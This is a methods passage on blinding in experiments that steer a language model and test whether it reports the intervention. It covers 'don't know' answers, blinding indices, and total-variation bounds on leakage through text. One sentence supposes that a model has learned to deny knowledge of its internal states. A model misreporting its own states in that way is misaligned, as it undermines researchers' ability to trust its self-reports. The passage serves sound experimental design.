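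"Don't know" answers create a different problem, because they can make blinding look successful even when every guess is correct. In a hypothetical trial from Muñoz Laguna and colleagues, 85 of 100 people in each arm answer "don't know" and the other 15 all guess correctly. The index is 0.15 in both arms, within the stricter of two common cut-offs for successful blinding (±0.2). This problem is likely with models, since one that has learned to deny knowledge of its internal states could easily produce the same pattern. Forcing a choice, or reading the probabilities the model gives to "active" and "sham", avoids the problem. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues advise against relying on cut-offs in any case, and prefer to report the estimates with their confidence intervals.

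If the model makes the guesses, they can reflect internal detection of the intervention, clues in the text or a habit of saying yes, so the experimenter also needs control questions with known answers. The index is useful for describing the whole experiment, but using the same guesses to select runs for the main analysis would bring back collider bias.

### What identical text guarantees

An audit can find a leak, but it can't prove that there isn't one. A mathematical bound shows why, and what would count as proof. It uses the total variation distance (TVD), which Lin and colleagues applied to the answers of simulated users. Here, TVD measures how much the two arms differ in how often each possible text occurs. It is 0 if the arms have the same distribution of texts, and 1 if no text occurs in both.

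Suppose the arm can influence the model only through text that the model didn't write. Then

|P(yes | active) − P(yes | sham)| ≤ TVD

This is because the model's probability of saying yes to a given text doesn't depend on which arm the text came from. The gap between the arms in how often the model says yes is largest when it always says yes to texts that are more common in the active arm and never to the others. The gap then equals the distance, so the bound holds for any model, however capable.

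The same distance limits the guesser. With equal numbers of active and sham runs, the best possible guesser is right in a share of runs equal to

(1 + TVD) / 2

A real guesser can do no better, so an accuracy of *a* implies a distance of at least 2*a* − 1. The guesser with 65% accuracy therefore points to a distance of at least 0.30, or 0.16 at the lower end of its confidence interval. The true distance could be much larger. A score of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, so it doesn't show whether the text contained no signal or the guesser was too weak to detect it. In Holtzman and West's tests, for example, DeepSeek matched Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories to their secrets only 56.7% of the time, while Opus did so 66.2% of the time.

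Experimenters can sometimes calculate the distance directly, because they wrote the code that produces the text. If an error message appears in 10% of active runs and no sham runs, and the text is otherwise the same, the distance is 0.10. Suppose the model reports a change in 50% of active runs and 10% of sham runs. The error message can account for at most 10 points of the 40-point difference, so the steering must have caused at least 30.

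A large distance doesn't show that the text affected the model's answers. If every active reply ends in a full stop and no sham reply does, the distance is 1 and the bound allows a gap of 100 points, even if the full stop has no effect. To measure the text's effect, the experimenter has to vary the text with the steering off, as in the bottom row of the crossed design.

If the text is identical in both arms, the distance between them is zero, and no reader, including any future model, can infer the assignment from it. Comparing the files can prove this in seconds, which no number of failed guesses could do. The guarantee holds only until the model writes its first token under steering. Replacing the model's turns with placeholder text extends the guarantee up to the final answer, and clearing the cache removes what steering left in it. With both in place, an unsteered model that still answers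 differently in the two arms would point to a fault in the harness.
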